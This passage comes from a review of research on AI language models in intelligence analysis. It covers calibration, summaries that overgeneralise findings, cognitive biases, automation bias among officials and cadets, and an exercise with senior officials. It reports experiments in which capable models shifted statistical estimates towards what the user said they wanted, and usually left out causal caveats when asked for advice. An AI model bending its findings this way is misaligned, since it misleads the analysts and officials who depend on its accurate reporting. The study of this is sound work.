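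Forecasting is closer to an analyst's work than answering quiz questions is. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examines 3,020 answers that EF-8B, a small forecasting model, gave to questions about events. The model's stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50 per cent and too high above it. Answers it gave a 93 per cent probability were right 70 per cent of the time, and those it gave 75 per cent were right only 44 per cent of the time. An analyst using the American scale would write 75 per cent as "likely", but the model's record at that level supported "unlikely".

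The researchers also trained a probe, a simple statistical tool that reads the model's internal activity, to predict whether each answer was right. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence, though the two were about equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The model's internal activity therefore yielded a better-calibrated estimate than the one it stated.

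A drafting tool also has to put probabilities into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models simulated output from a forecasting system, consisting of 100 probabilities clustered around a central value. Each model had to choose one of seven terms for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for using stronger likelihood terms for higher probabilities. Its choices were on average within eight points of the values that experts attach to the terms, while most of the other models, which were smaller, missed by 24 to 41 points. All nine tended to overstate likelihood, GPT-5.4 by only one point.

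GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 on certainty, and no model exceeded 0.40. The models kept choosing middling terms such as "somewhat certain", and they did no better when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave them the summary statistics directly. This part of the test was rather harsh, partly because "somewhat certain" was often defensible. For an event with roughly even odds, the simulated probabilities typically lay within seven points of the centre when they were most spread out and within two when they were least spread out. The score also penalised models for leaving terms unused. When the researchers scored certainty by variance instead, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57, still far below its result for likelihood.

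A model could correctly translate 70 per cent as "likely" and still attach "moderate confidence" to every judgement. Assigning analytic confidence is also harder than the task tested, because it requires judging the quality of the sources, and the test's 100 probabilities included no information about sources.

### Caveats lost in summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers or abstracts. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to those available in March 2025. The researchers checked whether the summaries broadened findings by dropping the limits on who was studied, presenting past results as present facts, or turning descriptions into recommendations.

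One abstract, for example, reported that an operation on leg veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional surgical options. DeepSeek's summary turned this result from one study into a general claim, calling the operation "a safe and effective treatment option" for such patients.

The table shows results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion. Each figure is the number of additional broad conclusions in the summaries. The "accuracy" prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

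| Model | Simple prompt | "Accuracy" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested |

Asking for accuracy made the results worse in every model given both prompts except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may prompt more of it, but they did not test this. An office that adds "be accurate" to its standard instructions should at least check how the phrase affects its own model's output.

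People summarising the same material did better. The researchers compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with those by experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts were specialists writing for other specialists, though, and a press office might have done worse.

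Some of the faults are minor. Changing "coffee did not increase" to "coffee does not increase" counts as turning a narrow claim into a broad one, but few readers would be misled. The same change of tense could be serious in intelligence. If a source said in March that bomber crews were arriving at the airfield, a June summary that says crews "are arriving" would present an old sighting as current.

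Later models have replaced all ten, so the rates can't be projected onto the models of late 2026. But the newer models in the study mostly did worse than the older ones, so it would be unwise to assume that the problem has gone away by itself.

### Answers that follow the request

The closest evidence on 2026 models concerns caveats in advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models on six cases about companies that had adopted AI. In one case, firms with AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have bought the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings. None of the cases contained enough evidence to show that AI had caused the result.

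Okumura gave the models the same facts with one of two instructions, either to examine them academically "from the perspective of causal relationships" or to give advice that a manager could use in a meeting. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause. In a further run, after the model gave its advice, Okumura added one sentence asking it to reconsider its judgement from the perspective of causal relationships.

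| Model | Cautious when asked to examine | Cautious when asked for advice | Cautious after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

Whether a response was cautious depended almost entirely on how the question was worded. Of the 35 cautious responses in the advice condition, 34 came from the one case where the user asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five cases, the user asked how to propose, introduce or explain something, and only one of the 200 responses was cautious.

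The contrast is less surprising than it looks, because the academic instruction practically asked for the caveat. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models tested, also did the scoring. Okumura checked 50 of its scores by hand and agreed with 90 per cent, but all 50 were for one model's advice. Neither point weakens the practical lesson that these models could produce the caveat but usually left it out when nobody asked for it. An official who asks for "lines to take" on why a congestion charge cut traffic in another city may get good lines that don't mention that a railway opened there in the same year.

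The user's wishes can also change the finding itself. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) created fictional price records for 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. They built in price rises of 7 to 10 per cent in three departments and none in three others, for an average rise of about 4.2 per cent by the end of the period. A competent but simpler analysis that averaged over all the months since the merger would give about 2 per cent.

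Fourteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, analysed the data by writing and running code. One prompt asked them to determine the effect of mergers on prices. Another began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger", and a third said the user wanted to show the opposite. The experiment also used a second copy of the data, relabelled as shops, and produced 2,160 responses in total.

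The best models generally gave higher estimates when the user wanted a rise and estimates closer to zero when the user wanted none. The shift towards zero was especially large in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the most accurate models under the neutral prompt. Allen and Peterson suggest that more capable models can find more ways to analyse the same data defensibly and are better at detecting what the user wants.

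A good research assistant who was told "I want to show" would adjust the presentation but still report the same number, though it is fair to object that the phrase is an instruction and the models roughly followed it. The link between accuracy and pliability is less secure than the shift itself, because it comes from 14 models and effectively one set of data. The shop version had the same statistical structure as the hospital version, so it could only rule out an effect peculiar to hospitals.

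The experiment also suggests an easy check. An analyst can ask the model for evidence that the runway is for bombers, then for evidence that it is for cargo, and then what it is for. If the model's probability changes with the request, she should not pass on any of the figures. If the figures agree, that shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

### Cognitive biases

Psychologists have identified many ways people misjudge evidence, and models trained on human writing may reproduce them. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models from early 2025 or before for eight of these biases. They wrote 220 scenario templates with psychologists, varied the details and length of the prompts, and collected 2.8 million responses. The models' average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8 to 57.3 per cent. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 did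 best, at about 18 per cent, and a very small version of Qwen2.5 did worst.

Anchoring, in which a number already mentioned pulls an estimate towards it, is an obvious danger for analysts. If an analyst tells a model that an earlier report counted 40 bombers and then asks for the model's own estimate, the 40 may influence the answer. GPT-4.1 gave the anchored answer in about 21 per cent of cases and o4-mini in 28 per cent. Confirmation bias was much rarer, appearing in under 1 per cent of cases for GPT-4.1. This seems inconsistent with the results on users' wishes, but the tasks were different. Choosing sensibly between two medicines in a short story is easier than resisting a client throughout a long statistical analysis.

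Some of the answers counted as "biased" were reasonable, so the overall rates need careful reading. In one example of what Knipper and colleagues call representativeness bias, one stranger wears overalls and the other wears dress trousers, and the model must say which is the therapist. The approved answer is that it could be either. Yet clothes are some evidence of occupation, just as parked military aircraft were evidence about Kent's airfield. The error would be to treat weak evidence as conclusive, and a multiple-choice answer can't show whether the model did that. Representativeness bias had some of the highest rates, including 47 per cent for GPT-4.1. Tiny models may also have chosen biased answers because they misunderstood the question.

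More detailed prompts usually helped. Across all the models, resistance to availability bias (judging an event likely because an example comes easily to mind) rose from 72 to 87 per cent. But added context lowered resistance to overattribution (explaining behaviour by character and ignoring circumstances) from 67 to 59 per cent. An analyst asking why a general cancelled a visit might therefore make the model's answer worse by including a vivid profile of him.

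### Good averages and hard cases

Some of these results are encouraging. GPT-5.4 matched words to probabilities well, and two frontier models were better calibrated than a human tester, though one person answering multiple-choice questions is a much lower standard than a team of experienced forecasters. Even if a forecasting system proved well calibrated over thousands of questions about world events, a minister would still need to know what kinds of questions they were.

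A system's forecasts can be perfectly calibrated on average and still be far too high for one type of event. Suppose a system gives 1,000 events an 80 per cent chance, and 800 of them happen. Of these events, 950 are public ones such as elections and price movements, and 780 of them happen. The other 50 are secret military moves, of which only 20 happen, so the true rate for these is 40 per cent.

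Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Their study, for the Alan Turing Institute and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, draws on published research and on interviews with officials, academics and companies. It mentions a company's reportedly accurate predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and an American military system that predicted Taliban attacks. Such successes show little about reliability without a count of the false alarms. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy expected the technology to change quickly after their April 2025 study, but better models would not remove all the obstacles they describe.

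One obstacle to testing forecasts is that events such as coups are rare. If one country in a hundred has a coup each year, a system that gives every country a 1 per cent chance gets a Brier score of 0.0099, which is nearly perfect, without identifying which countries are at greater risk. It also takes a long time to detect a bad forecast of a rare event. Suppose a system gives 20 possible invasions a 5 per cent chance each, and none happens. That would occur 36 per cent of the time if 5 per cent were right and 82 per cent of the time if the true figure were 1 per cent, so the result is only weak evidence that 5 per cent is too high. Balakrishnan and colleagues add that most collections of conflict data contain too few cases, recorded in inconsistent ways.

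Secrecy limits the testing in another way, because researchers can score a forecast only once they know what happened. It may take decades to learn whether a state moved warheads into a certain bunker, so public test sets will contain few such questions. Intelligence evidence, such as an intercepted fragment of speech, also looks little like a news article. A model's stated probabilities can become less reliable even when it moves from one set of news questions to another. On a set named after the broadcaster Al Jazeera, EF-8B's stated probabilities did little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

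Deception also makes conflict harder to forecast than the weather. Balakrishnan and colleagues compare conflict with the weather, where even a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms that forecasters understand well. But a storm has no reason to disguise itself, while a government planning an attack can park decoy aircraft, plant false messages or repeat an exercise until it looks routine. If every earlier exercise ended peacefully, a model trained on them will give a low probability of war even when the next exercise is cover for an invasion. Human analysts can be fooled this way too, but they can ask who gains if they believe the pattern.

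Balakrishnan and colleagues see more promise in using AI to track signs of rising risk and to set out possible outcomes soon after a shock. They would have analysts treat a model's output as one item to compare with others rather than as finished intelligence. They also argue that generative AI is less prone to the cognitive biases that affect people, but the study of 45 models gives some reason to doubt this.

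### Remedies tested on models

One of the simplest remedies is repeated sampling, in which the user asks the model the same question many times and takes the most common answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a version that also averages the confidence stated with that answer. The calibration error was still about 18 points on questions like those in the training data and 31 points on unfamiliar ones. Repetition can reveal a mistake only if the model's answers vary. In the wording test, GPT-5.4's answers were perfectly consistent, including on certainty, where it scored badly.

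CalibSFT, further training meant to bring stated confidence into line with accuracy, helped more in the same paper's tests. Combined with repeated sampling, it reduced the calibration error from 18 to 10 points on familiar questions and from 31 to 18 on unfamiliar ones. When confidence was instead calculated from the probabilities of the digits in the stated figure, training improved the Brier score on unfamiliar questions from 0.31 to 0.23. Always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.25, so the model went from worse than that to only slightly better. Even after training, the calibration error with repeated sampling was nearly twice as large on unfamiliar questions, and much of an agency's material would be unfamiliar.

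Calibration training can also fail. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B so that its stated confidence would reflect how often its repeated answers agreed. The version the researchers had committed to in advance did not work. A variant they devised after seeing the results did, but it needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

Another approach, described in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), reads a model's internal estimate of its own accuracy and directly steers its stated confidence to match. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Like the probe on EF-8B, it requires access to the model's internal workings. An agency can get that access by running an open model on its own computers, but usually not when it uses a commercial model over a network.

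Peters and Chin-Yee found that lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls the randomness in its choice of words, helped with summaries. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76 per cent lower at 0 than at 0.7. Many chat windows do not offer this setting, so the agency's engineers would have to set it for everyone.

Okumura's one-sentence follow-up had the largest effect on caveats, raising the share of cautious responses to between 73 and 100 per cent. It may have worked where "be accurate" failed because it named something specific to check, though the two experiments also used different models and tasks. All six of his cases had weak evidence, so the experiment can't show whether the same sentence would make a model add needless caveats about a sound randomised trial. That matters because a reviewer who sees the same warning on every paper will soon stop reading it. A fair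 test would mix strong and weak evidence and count both missed and needless warnings.

Okumura also proposes a second-model audit, in which one model drafts the advice and another checks its causal claims. He tested only models reconsidering their own answers, so his recovery rates do not measure how often an auditor would catch errors. The auditor would not have received the user's request to make a case, which should help, but it could still misread things the same way the first model did.

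Source-linked answers, in which each claim links to the passage behind it, help reviewers check a model's output. Reviewers can find invented references, which have already appeared in official reports, and can see when "were arriving in March" has become "are arriving". Links do not calibrate the model's stated confidence, and a claim can go well beyond the real passage it links to. To measure the benefit, an agency could alter tenses and remove caveats in a batch of summaries, then compare how many of these errors its reviewers catch with and without the links.

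## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

An analyst has to decide how far to rely on a language model, however well it performs, and a minister has to decide how far to rely on the analyst. Researchers have tested how people make such decisions, mostly with officials on training courses, cadets and members of the public. In most of these experiments the advice was a single label or probability, not a written draft, so the results are better evidence of how people treat advice in general than of what happens when an analyst edits a model's summary of intercepts.

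### Officials' own over-confidence

Officials are over-confident even without AI. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials attending four defence colleges, including the US National War College. They came from more than forty NATO members and partner countries. Each person estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

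When these officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance, it was true 57 per cent of the time, a gap as wide as those found in some language models. When they gave it 10 per cent, it was true 32 per cent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering "50 per cent" to everything. The statements they rated as likelier were true more often, so they did know something, but they lost that advantage by claiming too much certainty. Friedman calculates that 96 per cent of them would have scored better if they had made every estimate less extreme. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys online were about as over-confident.

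Part of the gap may come from the choice of questions. Quiz writers tend to leave out statements that everyone can judge correctly, and people usually look more over-confident on hard questions than on easy ones. Friedman used more than 250 questions and found over-confidence in virtually every subset, so a few trick questions can't explain the gap, but a set that was hard throughout might. Subtracting 33 points from the confidence an official states at work would therefore be a mistake.

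Friedman also found that officials lean towards whichever claim they are asked about. He asked some of them for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chances that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 110, and the total exceeded 100 for 244 of the 280 questions he tested this way. This could matter to a reviewer who has to judge an AI draft's suggestion that the runway is for bombers. Friedman did not test that situation, but his remedy of weighing several hypotheses at once would suit it. The reviewer could divide 100 per cent among bombers, cargo aircraft and anything else, so that raising the probability of one explanation means lowering that of another.

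Finished intelligence assessments may not be over-confident. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, which found that 1,514 forecasts from the Middle East division of Canada's intelligence secretariat were under-confident. The analysts made those forecasts as part of their work, whereas Friedman's officials were giving quick answers to a survey.

The difference complicates his suggestion that readers treat an outcome that seems likely as closer to 60 per cent than 90, and correct other people's advice in the same way. A minister who did that to the Canadian forecasts would have made them worse. If the analyst, her reviewer and the minister had all taken the same course, they might also mark an estimate down three times. It would be better to show each reader the track record of the office that wrote the estimate and let her correct for that.

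### Numbers, words and the decision

Kent's "poets" feared that numbers would make a judgement seem more precise than it was. If they were right, a minister who reads "65 per cent" should be more willing to act than one who reads "likely". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 officials at two military colleges, most of them American officers around the rank of colonel, and on members of the public online. Participants read about a proposed operation, such as a raid to free three American aid workers held by ISIS in Syria. Some saw every probability in words and others saw percentages. They then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for the operation and, separately, their support for waiting for more information.

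Using numbers instead of words either made people more cautious or made no significant difference. Among 199 officials who saw only the hostage case, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The other 208 officials also judged a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents, and numbers made no significant difference to their support for acting across all three cases. Online, numbers lowered support by 0.45 points.

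This is good evidence against the fear that a percentage pushes officials into action, but weaker evidence that numbers made them think harder about risk, because the plan described in numbers may have been worse than the one described in words. The last column below comes from an older review of how people interpret such terms, which Friedman and colleagues used elsewhere in their paper to check their scoring.

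| Claim in the hostage case | Words shown | Number shown | Usual reading of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are in the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, special forces can rescue them | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| ISIS will wound or kill American soldiers | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| The raid will harm civilians | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

An official who read "unlikely" in the usual way would have thought the danger to civilians less than half as great as a colleague who saw "35 per cent" did. But the officials who received words saw all seven terms in order, which may have brought their reading closer to the intended one. If misreading does explain the result, the words made the raid look safer than the analysts thought it was, and the numbers corrected that impression.

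Better lists of terms for expressing uncertainty might also help. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, based such lists on evidence of how people interpret the words. Readers understood these lists better than those then used by the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence.

Expressing probabilities as percentages can make people's estimates less accurate. Friedman and colleagues also had the 208 officials estimate probabilities themselves, either in words or in percentages. Those using percentages chose more extreme values, and their Brier scores were 14 per cent worse. The gap ranged from 6 to 17 per cent under other scoring methods. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the gap, and there was no significant difference among officials who scored better than the median.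 An agency that wants analysts to write percentages should therefore train them first.

The probabilities in the hostage case came from human analysts, so none of this settles how officials would react to a percentage from a machine. It also doesn't help with analytic confidence, a term that analysts and decision-makers often struggle even to define, according to *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017). A minister who reads "65 per cent, low confidence" may therefore not know what "low confidence" adds.

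### Following a machine's identification

To measure automation bias, researchers need a machine that is sometimes wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's from certain visible features. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds. In each timed round, they gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from a "team member", and could then change their answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the recommendation was right or wrong at random.

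People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

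The curve is least certain for the most knowledgeable people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The switching percentages also include people who dropped a wrong answer after good advice, which is good use of the AI rather than bias. When the description said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, participants switched more often for the human analyst than for the algorithm.

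Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated good advice from bad. They repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Apart from the practice scores, the figures below cover only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the answer against a guide.

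| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of AI-advised rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of AI-advised rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public group, even though the cadets probably had more correct answers to abandon. Kahn and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have proved, that the academy's training in AI and military decisions made the difference. Other explanations seem about as plausible. The public group got 52 per cent of the practice questions right, against 50 per cent expected from guessing, so many of them had little reason to stand by their own answers. The analysis adjusts for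 practice scores, but a score out of five measures skill only roughly. The public group also took the test in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes.

The bottom row of the table probably overstates how often people rejected good advice. The rate is nearly half for both groups, but the number of rounds matches the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure probably includes people who were right from the start. Kahn and colleagues call the result "algorithm aversion", meaning unwarranted distrust of a machine, but concede that people may have kept their answers for other reasons.

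West Point cadets will soon be army officers, so they resemble the people who will use military AI more closely than an online panel does. But the task, identifying an aircraft in ten seconds, is much more like the work of an air-defence crew than that of an analyst who spends a week deciding what a runway is for.

### Prior views and fluent explanations

Analysts usually have an opinion before they open the AI tool. Selective adherence means following advice that fits that opinion and discounting advice that does not. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for selective adherence and automation bias in three Dutch experiments. The first two had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants received equivalent predictions from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not follow the algorithm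 more than the expert in any of the experiments.

The second experiment did find selective adherence, with people following advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a social group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the civil servants were wary because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in handling childcare benefits. If so, the result may reflect the timing of the study more than how civil servants usually treat advice.

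If an algorithm is less accurate than an expert, people who follow both equally are following the algorithm too much. In intelligence work, an analyst who already believes a rival state is hostile might immediately accept a model's finding that a site is a bomber base, but send back a finding that it is a cargo terminal for more work. This would be worse with a language model than with the Dutch algorithm, because language models tend to shift their findings towards what users have said they want, so the analyst would be choosing among answers that already favoured her view.

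Language models also supply a fluent explanation, which the aircraft algorithm did not. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely it was that models had answered multiple-choice and short-answer questions correctly. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

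It is understandable that readers respond to length, because a long explanation from a colleague is some evidence that she has worked on the problem. But a model can produce one in seconds about anything. Okumura adds that models write about every subject in the same voice, so a reader who has no procedure for checking a particular field has little besides length to judge by. These readers were judging short quiz answers, though. An analyst who has the source documents and time to consult them might do better.

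### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is about what to count as automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn count changed answers, Kahn and colleagues count changes from right to wrong, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count how much more people follow an algorithm than an expert. Analysts who accepted every recommendation, whether from a person or a machine, would change their answers often and make many errors, yet they would show no automation bias in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's Dutch experiments. An agency worried about false claims in its products should care most about the errors.

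Expertise seems to help, but the evidence is mixed on which kind. In the nine-country experiment, people who got every practice question right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25 per cent of the time. Knowledge of AI also mattered in that experiment. But when Kahn and colleagues analysed the cadets and the public group together, neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, after accounting for which group a person was in. This fits poorly with the view that teaching people about AI protects them. The cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice, possibly because of military training, motivation or a habit of sticking to decisions.

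The effect of time pressure is hard to separate from that of difficulty. In the nine-country experiment, participants switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft. Relying on an adviser may have been sensible when a key feature was hidden. Okumura cites a review of aviation, medical and military research which found that people are especially prone to skip checks when they have a lot to think about, as analysts do in a crisis.

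How easily advice can be checked probably matters more for intelligence work than any of this. A linguist can check a translation by replaying the intercept, but an analyst can't yet check a forecast that bombers will arrive next year. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The finding applies only to such tasks, but a user may not know in advance which they are. It is one of the more worrying results because consultants' work is closer to an analyst's than spotting aircraft is.

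Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation research which found that people made more errors of over-reliance with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a translation tool gets 20 sentences in 100 wrong and a wary reviewer catches half of them, leaving 10 errors. A better tool gets only 5 wrong, but the reviewer has stopped expecting mistakes and catches one, leaving 4. The final translation has fewer errors, but the reviewer now catches only one in five of the tool's mistakes instead of half, so an office that relies on the review to catch a rare and serious mistranslation would probably miss it.

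### Countermeasures

The quickest countermeasure tested took two minutes. Friedman showed a randomly chosen group of his officials a graph of their predecessors' over-confidence and explained that nearly everyone would have scored better by claiming less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 for officials who did not see the graph. Almost all of the improvement came from more cautious estimates, but the trained officials still did worse than if they had answered "50 per cent" throughout. They took the survey immediately after the training, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted. Longer training has improved accuracy elsewhere. Friedman cites a set of six videos for intelligence analysts and a one-hour online course for volunteer forecasters.

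Warnings have a mixed record. In the aircraft experiments, some advisers came with a notice that they were "still undergoing testing", while others had supposedly completed it. In the nine-country sample, people who received AI advice switched less than two percentage points more often when the AI had completed its testing. The notice made no significant difference among the 702 young people whom Kahn and colleagues compared with the cadets, but the cadets switched nearly twice as often for a fully tested adviser. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That is a little generous, because the advice in this experiment was right or wrong at random whatever the notice said, so the label gave the cadets no information about accuracy. In an agency, the same habit would be useful only if the tools marked as tested were more accurate.

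Stating uncertainty in the text itself looks more promising. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded models' explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, readers estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This works only if the model has a usable internal estimate of its confidence and someone can access it.

The hostage case suggests that showing uncertainty can also slow people down. Officials who saw percentages were nearly one point more willing to wait for more information. Waiting is helpful if new intelligence is likely to arrive, but seriously harmful if ISIS is about to move the hostages. The experiment measured only what officials preferred and could not show whether their choices were right.

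The remedy favoured in Siddique's theoretical model is to have people decide before they see the advice. Kahn and colleagues also cite a research review which concluded that the best designs make users check a machine's output independently. The aircraft experiments cannot show whether deciding first works, because every participant answered before seeing the advice. They do show that it is not a complete remedy, since the public group still switched to the AI's wrong answer in about 18 per cent of the easier rounds in which they received one. A proper trial would randomly assign analysts to see the AI draft before or after writing their own answer, then compare their errors and the hours they spent. Hours matter because an analyst who does the work herself first gives up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

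Organisations can also try to learn from accidents. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine failures involving Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air-defence systems, and recommend training, better design and better procedures. Such case studies can show how over-reliance contributed to a crash, but not how many errors a particular course or screen design would prevent.

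### Assessments that pass through several people

In the aircraft experiments and the surveys of officials, one person gave one answer and nobody reviewed it. When several people must approve an assessment, the number of errors that get through depends on how independent their checks are, as it did with the filter's false flags. At the cadets' rate of about 8 per cent, a wrong identification would get past three people in about one case in 2,000 if each judged it afresh. If the second and third relied on the first one's approval, it would get through in 8 per cent of cases, about 160 times as often.

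A given office presumably falls between the two. Friedman notes that groups sometimes reduce individual errors, particularly when their members bring different views and information, and sometimes make them worse, particularly when members think alike. He leaves open which effect institutional procedures usually have. The under-confident Canadian forecasts suggest that review can at least restrain certainty, but Mandel and Barnes studied finished judgements and did not compare them with the analysts' first impressions.

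Later readers may also know less than the first reader about where a recommendation came from. A cadet knew that it came from an algorithm and whether the algorithm had completed its testing. A minister who reads only the finished product may know neither, so a warning label on the tool cannot influence her. She might then trust a sentence as much as she trusts the analyst, even if the analyst copied it from the machine.

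People can also over-rely on a machine by failing to act because it gave no alert, which is called an error of omission. The West Point experiment could test only errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. The buried freight contract would lead to an error of omission, because reviewers would have no recommendation to question.

Motivation differs too. The cadets received a little course credit for completing the survey. An analyst's career may depend on an assessment, which could make her more careful in checking it or more reluctant to contradict a tool that her managers have just bought.

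An agency could study the whole process, from summary to policymaker, using old cases whose outcomes it already knows. It would give several teams the same file with an AI summary containing one mistranslation and one missing caveat, and give other teams that file with a human-written summary containing the same two faults. Each team's draft would go through the usual reviewers to an official, who would state the probability she took from it. The agency could then count how many faults survived with each kind of summary, and compare the probabilities stated at each stage to see where certainty rose.

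## Interviews and exercises with analysts and decision-makers

Testing how cadets identify aircraft in ten seconds can't show what a senior civil servant would do with an intelligence assessment that relies partly on AI. For their study of British intelligence, Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials between June 2023 and January 2024. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from a range of departments and agencies talked through an invented crisis. The participants' comments are good evidence of what officials want to know about AI, but much weaker evidence of how they would act.

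### The election exercise

The January 2024 exercise concerned election security. The officials discussed assessments that supposedly drew on a machine-learning classifier, software that sorts material into categories. The researchers had invented the system and its outputs but kept both technically plausible. They wanted to find out how much technical detail senior officials need before they will trust AI-based intelligence in a high-stakes decision.

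The officials questioned the AI-based material much harder than they normally question other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose workings nobody could interpret, and wanted supporting evidence, from open or secret sources, that a person could follow. A minority also asked how the model had performed in tests, what data its makers had trained it on and where it had been used before.

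The officials had more confidence in AI's ability to identify an event than in its ability to determine the cause. Suppose a classifier flagged 300 accounts that had all begun posting false closing times for polling stations. Officials with this view would treat the flag as grounds for an investigation, but they would not accept the software's conclusion that a foreign government was behind the posts. They also would not take drastic action based on the AI material alone.

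This distinction is sensible because anyone can look at the posts, whereas blaming a government means ruling out other explanations. But identification is not always the safer task. If only a few accounts in a million belong to foreign agents, even a good classifier will flag mostly innocent accounts, as with the intercepted messages. The exercise also used a system that attaches labels without explaining them. A language model will fluently supply a cause whenever asked, and officials might find that explanation harder to resist than a label.

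Technical knowledge varied widely among the 16 officials. Those who knew more led the conversation, and the others could not follow parts of it. One official admitted knowing very little about AI and said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Another would not have made a policy decision without first hearing from an expert about the model. The officials regarded the technical specialist in the room as essential.

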